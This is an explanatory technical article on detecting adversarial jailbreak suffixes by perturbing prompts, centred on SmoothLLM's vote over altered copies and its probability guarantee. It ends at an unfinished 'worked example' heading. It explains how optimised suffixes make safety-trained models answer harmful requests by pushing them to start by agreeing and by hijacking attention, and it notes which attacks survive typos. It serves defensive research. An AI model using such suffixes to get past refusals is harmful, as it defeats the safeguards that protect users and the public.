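# Detecting adversarial suffixes in language-model prompts by perturbing the input

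## What is an adversarial suffix, and how can changing a prompt expose it?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that, when appended to a harmful request, makes a safety-trained language model answer it instead of refusing. Attackers find these suffixes by automated search. The suffixes usually look like gibberish to a human reader, with word fragments and stray punctuation, and tend to stop working when a few characters change. But an ordinary question usually still gets an ordinary answer when it contains a few typos. A defender can therefore run altered copies of an incoming prompt through the model and treat a sudden change in its behaviour as a sign of attack.

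### How a model refuses, and how a prompt gets round it

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, harmful or not. They then give it safety training. In the simplest form, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), they train the model further on harmful queries paired with refusals. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

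The resulting refusals are formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. It began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. These opening words strongly affect the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues forced the version of the model without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when the first tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, safety-trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Suffix attacks exploit this dependence on the opening words by making the model likely to start by agreeing, which keeps it from starting a refusal.

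Later training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens. But in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three open models, and none of the three methods spread refusal widely through the network without making something else worse.

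A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal $G$, a prompt $P$ such that a judge rules that the model's answer to $P$ fulfils $G$. In a suffix attack, $P$ is the request with a string $S$ appended.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known suffix attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches automatically for suffixes, guided by the model's gradients, which are numbers that show how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker therefore needs the model's weights to run GCG directly, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

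A prompt-level attack is a jailbreak in fluent text, with no such string. It may be a role-play, a fictional frame or a request reworded to look innocent. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these attacks into ready-made templates, rewritten requests and prompts that another language model writes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) classes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) as prompt-level. PAIR belongs to the last group, since a second model drafts a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. There is no obvious reason why a few typos would stop a persuasive paragraph from working, so the case for a detector that relies on fragility is much weaker here.

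The boundary is blurry in practice. Some search methods produce readable suffixes, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) designed the benchmark of 1,012 suffix attacks in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* with these in mind. The strongest attack that Chao and colleagues tested combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by search.

### The scheme that the detectors share

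Perturbation, in this field, means a deliberate change that the defender makes to the prompt or to the model's internal representation of it. Detectors that perturb differ a good deal in detail but follow one plan:

1. Take the incoming prompt $P$.
2. Make $N$ altered copies, $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$. The detector may change random characters, delete tokens, paraphrase, or add noise to the embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which the model represents tokens.
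3. Run the protected model on the copies, or run a safety filter, meaning a classifier that labels a text harmful or safe.
4. Boil the results down to one number, the statistic.
5. Compare the statistic with a threshold, and flag the prompt if it lies on the wrong side.

A simple version counts refusals. Let $h(Q_j)$ be 1 if the model refuses copy $Q_j$ and 0 if it answers. The detector computes

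$$s(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h(Q_j)$$

and flags $P$ when $s(P)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the model answers a prompt as it arrived but refuses eight of ten altered copies. Then $s(P) = 0.8$, and with $\tau = 0.5$ the detector raises the alarm. The likely story is that the changes broke the suffix and left the harmful request readable, so the model's ordinary refusal came back. A question about baking bread, with as many typos, should draw no refusals at all. Other detectors measure how far the answers to the copies differ from one another, or raise the alarm as soon as a single copy looks harmful.

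*SALLIE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes perturbation-based detectors as checking whether a model behaves consistently under several transformations of one input, and identifies the repeated model calls as their drawback. Other detectors examine the unaltered prompt once. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for the point in a prompt where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly shifts.

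The idea came from image recognition. A network that labels photographs can go wrong when an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, building on earlier work by Lecuyer and others, studied a remedy: add random noise to the image many times over, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. They also proved how much protection this buys. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top label and the runner-up come up with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then no change smaller than

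$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and distance is the straight-line distance between images. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is about 0.64.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to jailbreaks, replacing the noise with random character changes and the vote over labels with a vote over the model's answers. It also has a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on how often a defence succeeds under stated assumptions. The certificate assumes that a suffix fails once enough of its characters change, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the classifier.

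### Flagging, neutralising and answering safely

Researchers in this field often conflate three aims. Flagging a prompt means deciding that it is an attack, after which someone must still choose how to respond. Neutralising it means altering the prompt so that the suffix no longer works, which can be done without deciding whether the prompt contains one. Returning a safe answer means that the system as a whole gives the user nothing harmful, regardless of how it does so.

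SmoothLLM shows why the difference between detecting an attack and neutralising it matters. Robey and colleagues say in their abstract that the method combines its results "to detect adversarial inputs", but it votes only on whether most of the altered copies still produce a harmful answer. The result is no for both a bread recipe and an attack that the character changes have disarmed. The vote doesn't need to distinguish them, since the system only has to return a harmless reply. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence that the system neutralises attacks, but little evidence of how well it would detect them among ordinary prompts.

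### What each side knows and controls

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Some attackers without the weights can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. In the tests that Chao and colleagues standardised, the attacker writes the user's prompt, with a suffix of any length, but cannot edit the developer's standing instructions or write the start of the model's answer.

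The defender sees only the prompt, not how it was written. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence by retraining, assumes that the defender does not know the attack algorithm and cannot tell harmless incoming prompts from hostile ones. Perturbation detectors work under similar limits. SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt, including the legitimate words, because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The defender does control how many copies of the prompt to make and how to change them, and many detectors need only ordinary query access to the model.

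An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Many published tests instead reuse suffixes found on the undefended model. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

### Measuring success

Four terms recur in the results. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, and the judge is the rule or model that decides whether a given answer counts as one. An invented example:

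| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 170/200, or 85%, and the false-alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, this detector would raise nearly sixty false alarms for every attack it caught.

Calculating the attack success rate requires more information. Suppose the undefended model gives harmful answers to 120 of the 200 attack prompts, a rate of 60%. The system blocks every prompt it flags, and 12 of the 30 attack prompts it misses get a harmful answer. The rate drops to 12/200, or 6%. A tester who had kept only the 120 prompts that worked on the undefended model would report 10% from the same run, along with a detection rate of 90%. Both testers' results are correct, but they aren't directly comparable because they are based on different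 sets of prompts.

### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes that someone can tell a harmful answer from a refusal. The oldest automatic judge, from Zou and colleagues, matches strings of text. Chao and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The string matcher agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and labeled 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a language model given a custom grading prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

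A heavily altered prompt may reach the model as nonsense, and the model may reply that the question is a jumble of unrelated words and symbols. This reply is harmless, but it isn't a standard refusal, and Robey and colleagues note that several judges count it as a jailbreak. The defence then looks less effective than it is. In some of their tests with four copies or fewer, altering 20% of the characters produced a higher measured attack success rate than altering fewer, which they attribute to the judge.

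Judges can also undercount harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers to eight judges and got compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. The small judges at the bottom of that range had labelled harmful answers "evasive", which could make a failed defence look successful. On encoded requests, which often produced garbled answers, the judges' counts of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100 out of 100.

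*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) goes further and reports that judges did barely better than chance against human labels on the answers that attacks produced. However, the study's 6,642 answers had all been labeled harmful by another automatic judge, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the finding applies only to disputed cases. Such cases are still fairly common when prompts are garbled. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) adds that searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" is less reliable on models that reason before they answer.

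Some defences also contain their own judge, such as SmoothLLM, which needs one to take its vote. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge inside the defence and Llama-3-70B to score the outcome, which avoids evaluating a defence with its own judge.

### The test prompts and the test models

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of prompts, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, for which any attempt to comply counts as success. All its prompts are harmful, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, 18% of them from AdvBench, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with one to describe businesses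 that have misused donations.

The choice of collection and judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Robey and colleagues measured a 51% success rate for GCG against undefended Llama 2 on AdvBench. Chao and colleagues measured 3% for the same attack and model on JailbreakBench, and they attribute the lower figures mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. A 3% success rate against a defended model could therefore reflect a large reduction or none, depending on the undefended rate with the same collection and judge.

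Nearly every study uses Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama, partly because GCG needs access to a model's weights. Robey notes that his comparison therefore has direct results only for those two. Both have unusual refusal rates. With no defence in place, Vicuna refused only 9% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, while Llama 2 refused more than 60%. A detector that counts refusals would struggle on Llama 2 even without an attack, at least on borderline topics like these. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, writing in May 2026, still tested on both, and their newest model was Qwen2.5. These models are several generations behind the ones people now use, and a newer model may not be vulnerable to the same suffixes or react to the same typos in the same way.

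## Why does changing a few characters stop an adversarial suffix from working?

The case for perturbation detectors began when Robey and colleagues altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in suffixes that GCG had found for AdvBench requests, then ran the attacks again. They inserted random characters at random places (an insertion), replaced randomly chosen characters with random new ones (a swap), or replaced one unbroken run of characters (a patch). With the suffixes intact, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. At nearly every level of alteration, the success rate fell by at least half. For some kinds of change, it fell below 1% once 10% of the characters had changed, which is about ten characters in a suffix of average length.

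It isn't clear which kinds of change did this. Robey and colleagues name insertions and patches in their text, but swaps in the caption to the same chart. The claim about patches is the doubtful one. In a separate test, they altered 10% of the whole prompt in each of two copies and counted the attack as successful only if both copies drew a harmful answer. The attack on Vicuna still worked 39.8% of the time with patches, compared with 19.1% with insertions and 13.9% with swaps. Patches were the least effective on Llama 2 as well. This is partly because a patch can miss the suffix. At the average lengths for Vicuna, a 17-character patch falls entirely inside the request about a third of the time. But patches also seem to do less damage even when they can't miss the suffix.

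### How quickly success falls, and where it stops

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, counted individual characters. They generated attacks for 500 harmful prompts, changed $k$ characters, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success didn't drop off a cliff at some value of $k$. It followed a curve of the form

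$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx a\,e^{-bk} + c$$

For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fit under swaps was $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$. At $k = 2$ the exponential is 0.471, which gives $0.292 \times 0.471 + 0.013$, or about 15%. The fit for patches was $0.165\,e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$. The two curves give these success rates:

| Characters changed | Swaps | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
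| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 8.6% |

With swaps, the part of the attack's success rate that can decay halves with every 1.8 additional characters changed. With patches, halving it takes about six characters. Changing ten characters is close to the 10% level in the earlier experiment, and a ten-character patch still lets the attack succeed almost one time in ten. The caption, which refers to swaps, is therefore the more believable of the two statements, although this curve doesn't quite fall below 1% for swaps either.

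The numbers don't carry over well between settings. The swap curve starts at 30.5%, while Robey and colleagues measured 51% for intact suffixes on Llama 2. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend refitting the curve for every combination of model, attack and type of change. The curve's shape is more dependable, since it fitted all their combinations with $R^2$ above 0.9.

They explain the shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a limited number of critical characters. If each random change has probability $p$ of hitting one, the chance that $k$ changes all miss is $(1-p)^k$, which equals $e^{-bk}$ with $b = -\ln(1-p)$. For swaps on Llama 2, $b = 0.376$ gives $p \approx 0.31$, so nearly a third of the characters would be critical. For patches, the same calculation gives only 0.11. If critical characters were scattered independently through the suffix, the two figures should agree, because it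 wouldn't matter whether the changes were adjacent. The gap suggests that critical characters are clustered, so a single patch can miss them.

The constant $c$ is the floor, the success rate that remains however large $k$ becomes. At 1.3%, it amounts to six or seven prompts out of 500. Kumarappan and Mehrotra read it mainly as a sign that some attacks are robust, which is possible, since 12 changes leave most of a 100-character suffix intact. But a suffix with nearly all its characters replaced is a random string, so any harmful answer to it has little to do with the attacker's search. The model may be willing to answer that request even with random text attached. The judge may also be scoring replies wrongly, as some judges do when prompts are garbled, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra do say that the floor varies with how the judge handles each model's output. Only an attack that survives every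 change would be a real miss for a detector. Whatever the cause, the curve doesn't reach zero, although SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that it does.

### Rare prompts, split tokens and overfitted strings

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that successful jailbreak prompts must be few and scattered among many failures, because attackers usually need many rounds of refinement to find one. Changing a few characters in a successful prompt will therefore probably produce one that fails.

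By Robey and colleagues' count, GCG's default settings use about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, which supports the claim that successes are rare. The second half of the argument doesn't follow from this, because successes could be rare and still be close together, as a persuasive role-play and its misspelt variants probably are. Rarity can explain fragility only if the successes are also isolated from one another, and that needs separate evidence.

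Another explanation is that the model receives tokens, not characters. Changing a single letter can split one long token into two or three short ones, each with a different embedding, so a small edit to the text may be a large change to the model's input. This would help explain why swaps do more damage than patches, since ten scattered changes can alter up to ten tokens, while ten adjacent ones alter only a few.

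But jailbreaks also fail when the token split stays the same. Lin and colleagues left the text alone and added noise to the embedding of the prompt's last token. Changing one randomly chosen number in that embedding could bring the refusal back, and changing more numbers gave no further benefit. Re-splitting probably strengthens the effect of a character change, but the model's sensitivity doesn't depend on it.

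A third possibility is that the search overfits. GCG scores each exact string by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. The score doesn't reward strings that still work after a few characters change, so the winning suffix may need every token in place.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, partly test whether suffixes overfit to the request they were tuned on. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, tuning each to a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. In a smaller comparison across models, the average suffix worked on 35% of instructions on Qwen2.5, 11% on Gemma 2 and 2% on Llama 3.1. Overfitting is therefore a reasonable description of the Llama results but not of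 the Qwen results.

However, these tests changed the request and kept the suffix, while a perturbation detector damages the suffix. A suffix could work for many requests and still need all its characters. The tests therefore don't rule out a narrower overfitting explanation, in which the suffix depends on its exact characters but not on the exact request. This explanation fits the decay curve well.

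### What the suffix does inside the model

When a user sends a prompt, the software adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark where the model's answer should begin. The model processes these template tokens last, just before it starts to write. They collect information from earlier tokens through attention, the operation that passes information from one position in the text to another.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. The attacks consistently failed, while blocking the suffix's other routes had much less effect. They also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

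To measure how far the suffix takes over, they computed a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output arriving at the last template token in some layer of the network, and $y_S$ the part of it that comes from the suffix. The score is

$$D_S = \frac{\langle y_S, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written instructions to comply. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all the output and the harmful request almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most telling layers.

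Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that the effect is causal by weakening the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens. With those connections at a tenth of their original strength, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks dropped by at most about two points.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured where this leaves the model. They used the refusal direction, which is the average internal activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes it refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. If $a_0$ is the activation for a bare request, $a_S$ the activation once the suffix is attached, and $v$ the refusal direction,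 the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\Delta = \langle a_0, v\rangle - \langle a_S, v\rangle$$

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests other than the ones they were tuned for. On every model, suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. The similarity between the new request and the original one mattered very little.

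Neither team altered the characters of a suffix, so the link to fragility is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suffixes push the model toward answering with varying strength, but the model either answers or refuses. A suffix that pushes the model only just past the point of refusal will therefore fail if edits weaken it slightly. If this is right, the suffixes that push hardest should survive the most edits, and some of them may be among those that still work at the floor of the decay curve.

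In many successful jailbreaks, the model seems to be close to refusing. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired successful jailbreaks with the plain requests that the model had refused. Their method copies the value of one activation component at one token from the refused request into the jailbreak, recalculates which component to change next, and repeats. On Llama 3.1, six to eight of these changes in the early layers were enough, on average, to make the model's answer begin as a refusal. Gemma 3, a larger model, needed about nine, in later layers. The changes were carefully chosen using the refused request as a guide, so the results show that the model is close to refusing, but not that a random typo would make it refuse.

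Kumar and Ahuja also cite earlier work in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This could be reconciled with the finding that the suffix nearly eliminates the request's influence, if the model detects the harm while processing the request but little of that information reaches the template tokens, where the answer starts. This would also explain why a broken suffix so often produces a refusal instead of a random reply.

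### Harmless prompts must stay stable

To detect attacks this way, a defender needs typos to make the model refuse adversarial prompts but not ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues expect this difference because an attacker starts with a request that the model refuses and refines it until the model answers, so damaging the prompt tends to undo the refinement. The model never refused a request for a bread recipe, so typos shouldn't bring back a refusal. If the changes are too heavy, the model should become confused rather than refuse.

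They tested this by running each prompt at about 1,200 noise strengths, from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05, and sorting the answers into refusals, unaffected answers and gibberish. The jailbreaks, some of them fluent, came from five attack methods and targeted Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. At least one noise strength restored the refusal for every jailbreak they examined, while none caused a refusal for the harmless prompts.

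"Every" and "none" are too strong as general rules. When Lin and colleagues turned the idea into a detector with a limited search budget, it found a refusal for 99% to 100% of GCG prompts but only 52% to 68% of prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that writes fluent text. It also wrongly flagged up to 2% of harmless prompts, which were everyday instructions from two general collections. A novelist's question about poisons is much closer to the requests the model is trained to refuse, so we can be less sure that small changes wouldn't trigger a refusal.

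The brute-force result shows only that at least one noise setting restores refusal. A random change may be unlikely to do so, and a detector that makes ten random copies of a prompt works only if refusals are common among them.

Refusals and working jailbreaks were interleaved at noise strengths below about 20. Noise of one strength might restore the refusal, slightly stronger noise might leave the jailbreak working, and a further small increase might bring the refusal back. Above about 20, the answers were mostly gibberish. Lin and colleagues had expected weak noise to do nothing, moderate noise to restore the refusal, and strong noise to produce gibberish, and were roughly right only about the strong noise.

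A detector therefore can't settle on one perturbation strength and rely on a single altered copy. An unaffected answer at one strength is only weak evidence of what will happen at the next. The interleaving also provides some of the evidence that the rarity argument lacked, because it shows that, in this small part of the space at least, working jailbreaks occupy separate regions with refusals between them.

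The smooth exponential curve is an average over many prompts and many random changes, so an individual prompt can flip back and forth while the average falls steadily. The number of changed characters therefore predicts the outcome for a large set of attacks much better than for any one of them.

### Fluent attacks break less easily

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested PAIR prompts. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate generally fell more slowly than it did for adversarial suffixes, and it levelled off at a higher value. The overfitting explanation predicts this, since a PAIR prompt works through its meaning and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of tokens.

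Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open models with and without SmoothLLM. The defence used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters swapped in each copy. The average success rate of the jailbreaks was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without the defence, so the average depends almost entirely on the other two. On one of those, IBM's Granite 4.1, the defence lowered the success rate from 56% to 49%, a difference that could be chance. Random changes can also occasionally turn a refusal into an answer.

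Changing the input can also stop fluent jailbreaks such as PAIR prompts. These prompts can survive a few random typos but still fail when the defender searches for a change that breaks them. Lin and colleagues' search for suitable noise restored the refusal for 87% to 100% of successful PAIR prompts, depending on the model.

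## How does voting over randomly altered copies work, and what does its guarantee cover?

Random typos break most adversarial suffixes most of the time, but any single altered copy of a prompt may still get a harmful answer. SmoothLLM therefore makes several altered copies and takes a vote on the replies. Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for how often the vote should defeat a suffix attack. The algebra is mostly correct apart from one misprint, but the formula assumes the suffix has a property that the defender can't check.

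### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has three settings: the number of copies $N$, the share $q$ of characters to alter, and a margin $\gamma$. It works like this:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and alter a random share $q$ of the characters in each, by swaps, insertions or a patch. The new characters come at random from a set of 100 printable ones.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the replies $R_1, \dots, R_N$.
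3. Ask the judge about each reply. Let $J(R_j)$ be 1 if the judge calls it a jailbreak and 0 if not.
4. Take the vote, which is 1 if the share of jailbreaks exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise:

$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(R_j) > \gamma\right]$$

5. Return one reply, chosen at random from those whose verdict agrees with $V$.

With $\gamma = 1/2$ this is a majority vote. If three of ten replies are jailbreaks, $V = 0$ and the user gets one of the other seven. If seven are jailbreaks, $V = 1$ and the user gets one of those seven. In both cases the user gets a reply to an altered copy of the prompt, because the model never answers the original.

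Step 5 looks perverse when $V = 1$, because the system returns a harmful reply even though its own judge labeled three others harmless. The step makes more sense given the judge that Robey and colleagues used for GCG.

### What the vote detects

That judge checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and labels any reply without one a jailbreak, even a harmless reply such as a bread recipe. An ordinary question therefore gives $V = 1$, and the user receives an ordinary answer. When the typos break a suffix, most replies are refusals, so $V = 0$ and the user receives a refusal.

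With a keyword judge, SmoothLLM counts refusals. It flags a prompt ($V = 0$) when the share of copies refused, $s(P)$, is at least $1 - \gamma$. It also flags a harmful request with no suffix, since the model refuses those copies too. A defender could distinguish this case from a suffix attack by also running the original prompt, which SmoothLLM does not do. The model would refuse the plain request but answer the one with a working suffix.

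The keyword lists would make a crude detector in everyday use. The list for open models includes "Hello!" and "As an", and the list for closed models includes "legally", "creativity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee". These are reasonable signs of a deflection when every request is harmful, but they could also appear in an ordinary answer to someone asking for hobby ideas.

With a judge that recognises harmful content, such as Llama Guard, $V = 0$ no longer separates an attack from an ordinary question. $V = 1$ does indicate an attack, but only one that still works despite the typos. As a detector, this version would therefore miss the attacks that SmoothLLM is best at stopping.

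### Answering the original prompt

Answers to garbled prompts tend to be worse, so Robey and colleagues also tried using the copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt if $V = 0$. They set $N = 10$, $q = 5\%$ and $\gamma = (N-1)/N = 0.9$, so $V = 1$ only if all ten replies count as jailbreaks.

As printed, their rule returns the model's answer to the original prompt when $V = 0$, but that can't be the rule they ran. Typos that break a suffix in the copies give $V = 0$, and the original prompt still contains the working suffix, so the user would get the harmful answer. Every attack that works without the defence would also work with it, yet they measured GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench falling from 58% to 0% on Vicuna and from 34% to 2% on GPT-3.5.

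One rule that would fit these results is to answer the original prompt only if the model refuses none of the ten copies, and to refuse otherwise. With a keyword judge, that means answering the original when $V = 1$.

The high margin makes this rule strict. Suppose each altered copy of an attack has only a 30% chance of drawing a refusal. The attack gets through only if none of the ten copies draws one, which has probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A majority vote would let it through 85% of the time. The strict rule also raises more false alarms. If each altered copy of a harmless question has a 2% chance of drawing a refusal, the strict rule refuses the question 18% of the time, while a majority vote almost never does.

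### From typos to a probability

To derive their guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that each suffix has a breaking point. Let $G$ be a harmful request and $S$ a suffix that works on it. They call $S$ $k$-unstable if, for every string $S'$ of the same length,

$$J(\text{LLM}([G; S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S, S') \geq k$$

where $d_H$, the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which two strings differ. In other words, the attack always survives fewer than $k$ changed characters and always fails at $k$ or more.

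The rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix and $m_G$ to the request, and the defender swaps $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ of them. Let $X$ be the number of swaps that land in the suffix. This is like drawing $M$ balls without replacement from an urn of $m$ balls, $m_S$ of them red, and counting the red ones. The count follows the hypergeometric distribution:

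$$\Pr[X = r] = \binom{m_S}{r}\binom{m_G}{M - r}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

A random replacement can happen to match the character it replaces, with probability $1/v$ for an alphabet of $v$ characters. If $r$ swaps land in the suffix, the number $B_r$ that really change a character is therefore binomial, with $r$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1 - 1/v$. The chance $\alpha$ that one altered copy defeats the attack is the chance that at least $k$ suffix characters really change:

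$$\alpha = \sum_{r=k}^{\min(M, m_S)} \Pr[X = r]\,\Pr[B_r \geq k]$$

The misprint is in the first of these formulas, where Robey and colleagues wrote $\binom{M}{r}$ instead of $\binom{m_S}{r}$. With their version, the probabilities for a typical prompt add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the correct count.

SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so the number of copies $f$ that still let the attack through also follows a binomial distribution. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the vote succeeds if $f$ is at most half of $N$:

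$$\text{DSP} = \sum_{f=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \binom{N}{f}(1-\alpha)^{f}\alpha^{N-f}$$

DSP stands for defence success probability. Robey and colleagues' average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. For a prompt of that size, the formulas give:

| Characters swapped | Breaking point $k$ | $\alpha$ | DSP with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ($q = 5\%$) | 2 | 0.987 | over 99.9% |
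| 8 ($q = 5\%$) | 5 | 0.514 | 66% |
| 8 ($q = 5\%$) | 8 | 0.009 | about 0% |
| 16 ($q = 10\%$) | 2 | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |
| 16 ($q = 10\%$) | 5 | 0.992 | over 99.9% |
| 16 ($q = 10\%$) | 8 | 0.795 | 99.3% |

In the third row, all eight swaps would have to land in the suffix, which almost never happens. Doubling $q$ raises the result for the same suffix from nearly zero to 99.3%.

Under a majority vote, DSP approaches 1 as the defender adds copies if $\alpha$ is above one half, and approaches 0 if $\alpha$ is below one half. Adding copies therefore doesn't help when $q$ is too small to bring $\alpha$ above one half. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for instance, the defense succeeds 40% of the time with one copy, 35% with three and 25% with eleven.

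### Allowing some attacks to survive

No real suffix is likely to be $k$-unstable. The exponential decay in attack success suggests this, since success doesn't drop to zero at any number of changes. The definition also requires every string that differs from $S$ in at least $k$ places to fail. A second working suffix of the same length, found by a separate search, would therefore violate it, even though random typos will practically never turn one working suffix into another.

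Kumarappan and Mehrotra's replacement does. They call a suffix $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if

$$\Pr\left[J(\text{LLM}(Q)) = 1 \mid d_H(S, S') \geq k\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is a randomly altered copy of the whole prompt and $S'$ is its suffix. After $k$ or more changes, the attack may now survive with probability up to $\varepsilon$. They make no assumption about copies with fewer changes, and count all of them as failures of the defence. This gives a lower bound:

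$$\alpha \geq (1 - \varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M, m_S)} \Pr[X = i]$$

The new definition also closes a gap in the original proof by conditioning on $Q$. SmoothLLM alters the request along with the suffix, but the $k$-unstable condition covers only copies in which the request is intact. Robey and colleagues apply the condition, without comment, to copies with a garbled request.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the older assumption as overly conservative, but that is true only for small changes, where two swaps were enough to halve the success rate in their data. The assumption is optimistic about large changes, since it holds that no attack survives them, and this optimism is what matters for safety. Their analysis shows that the guarantee gets weaker as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero.

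### A worked example

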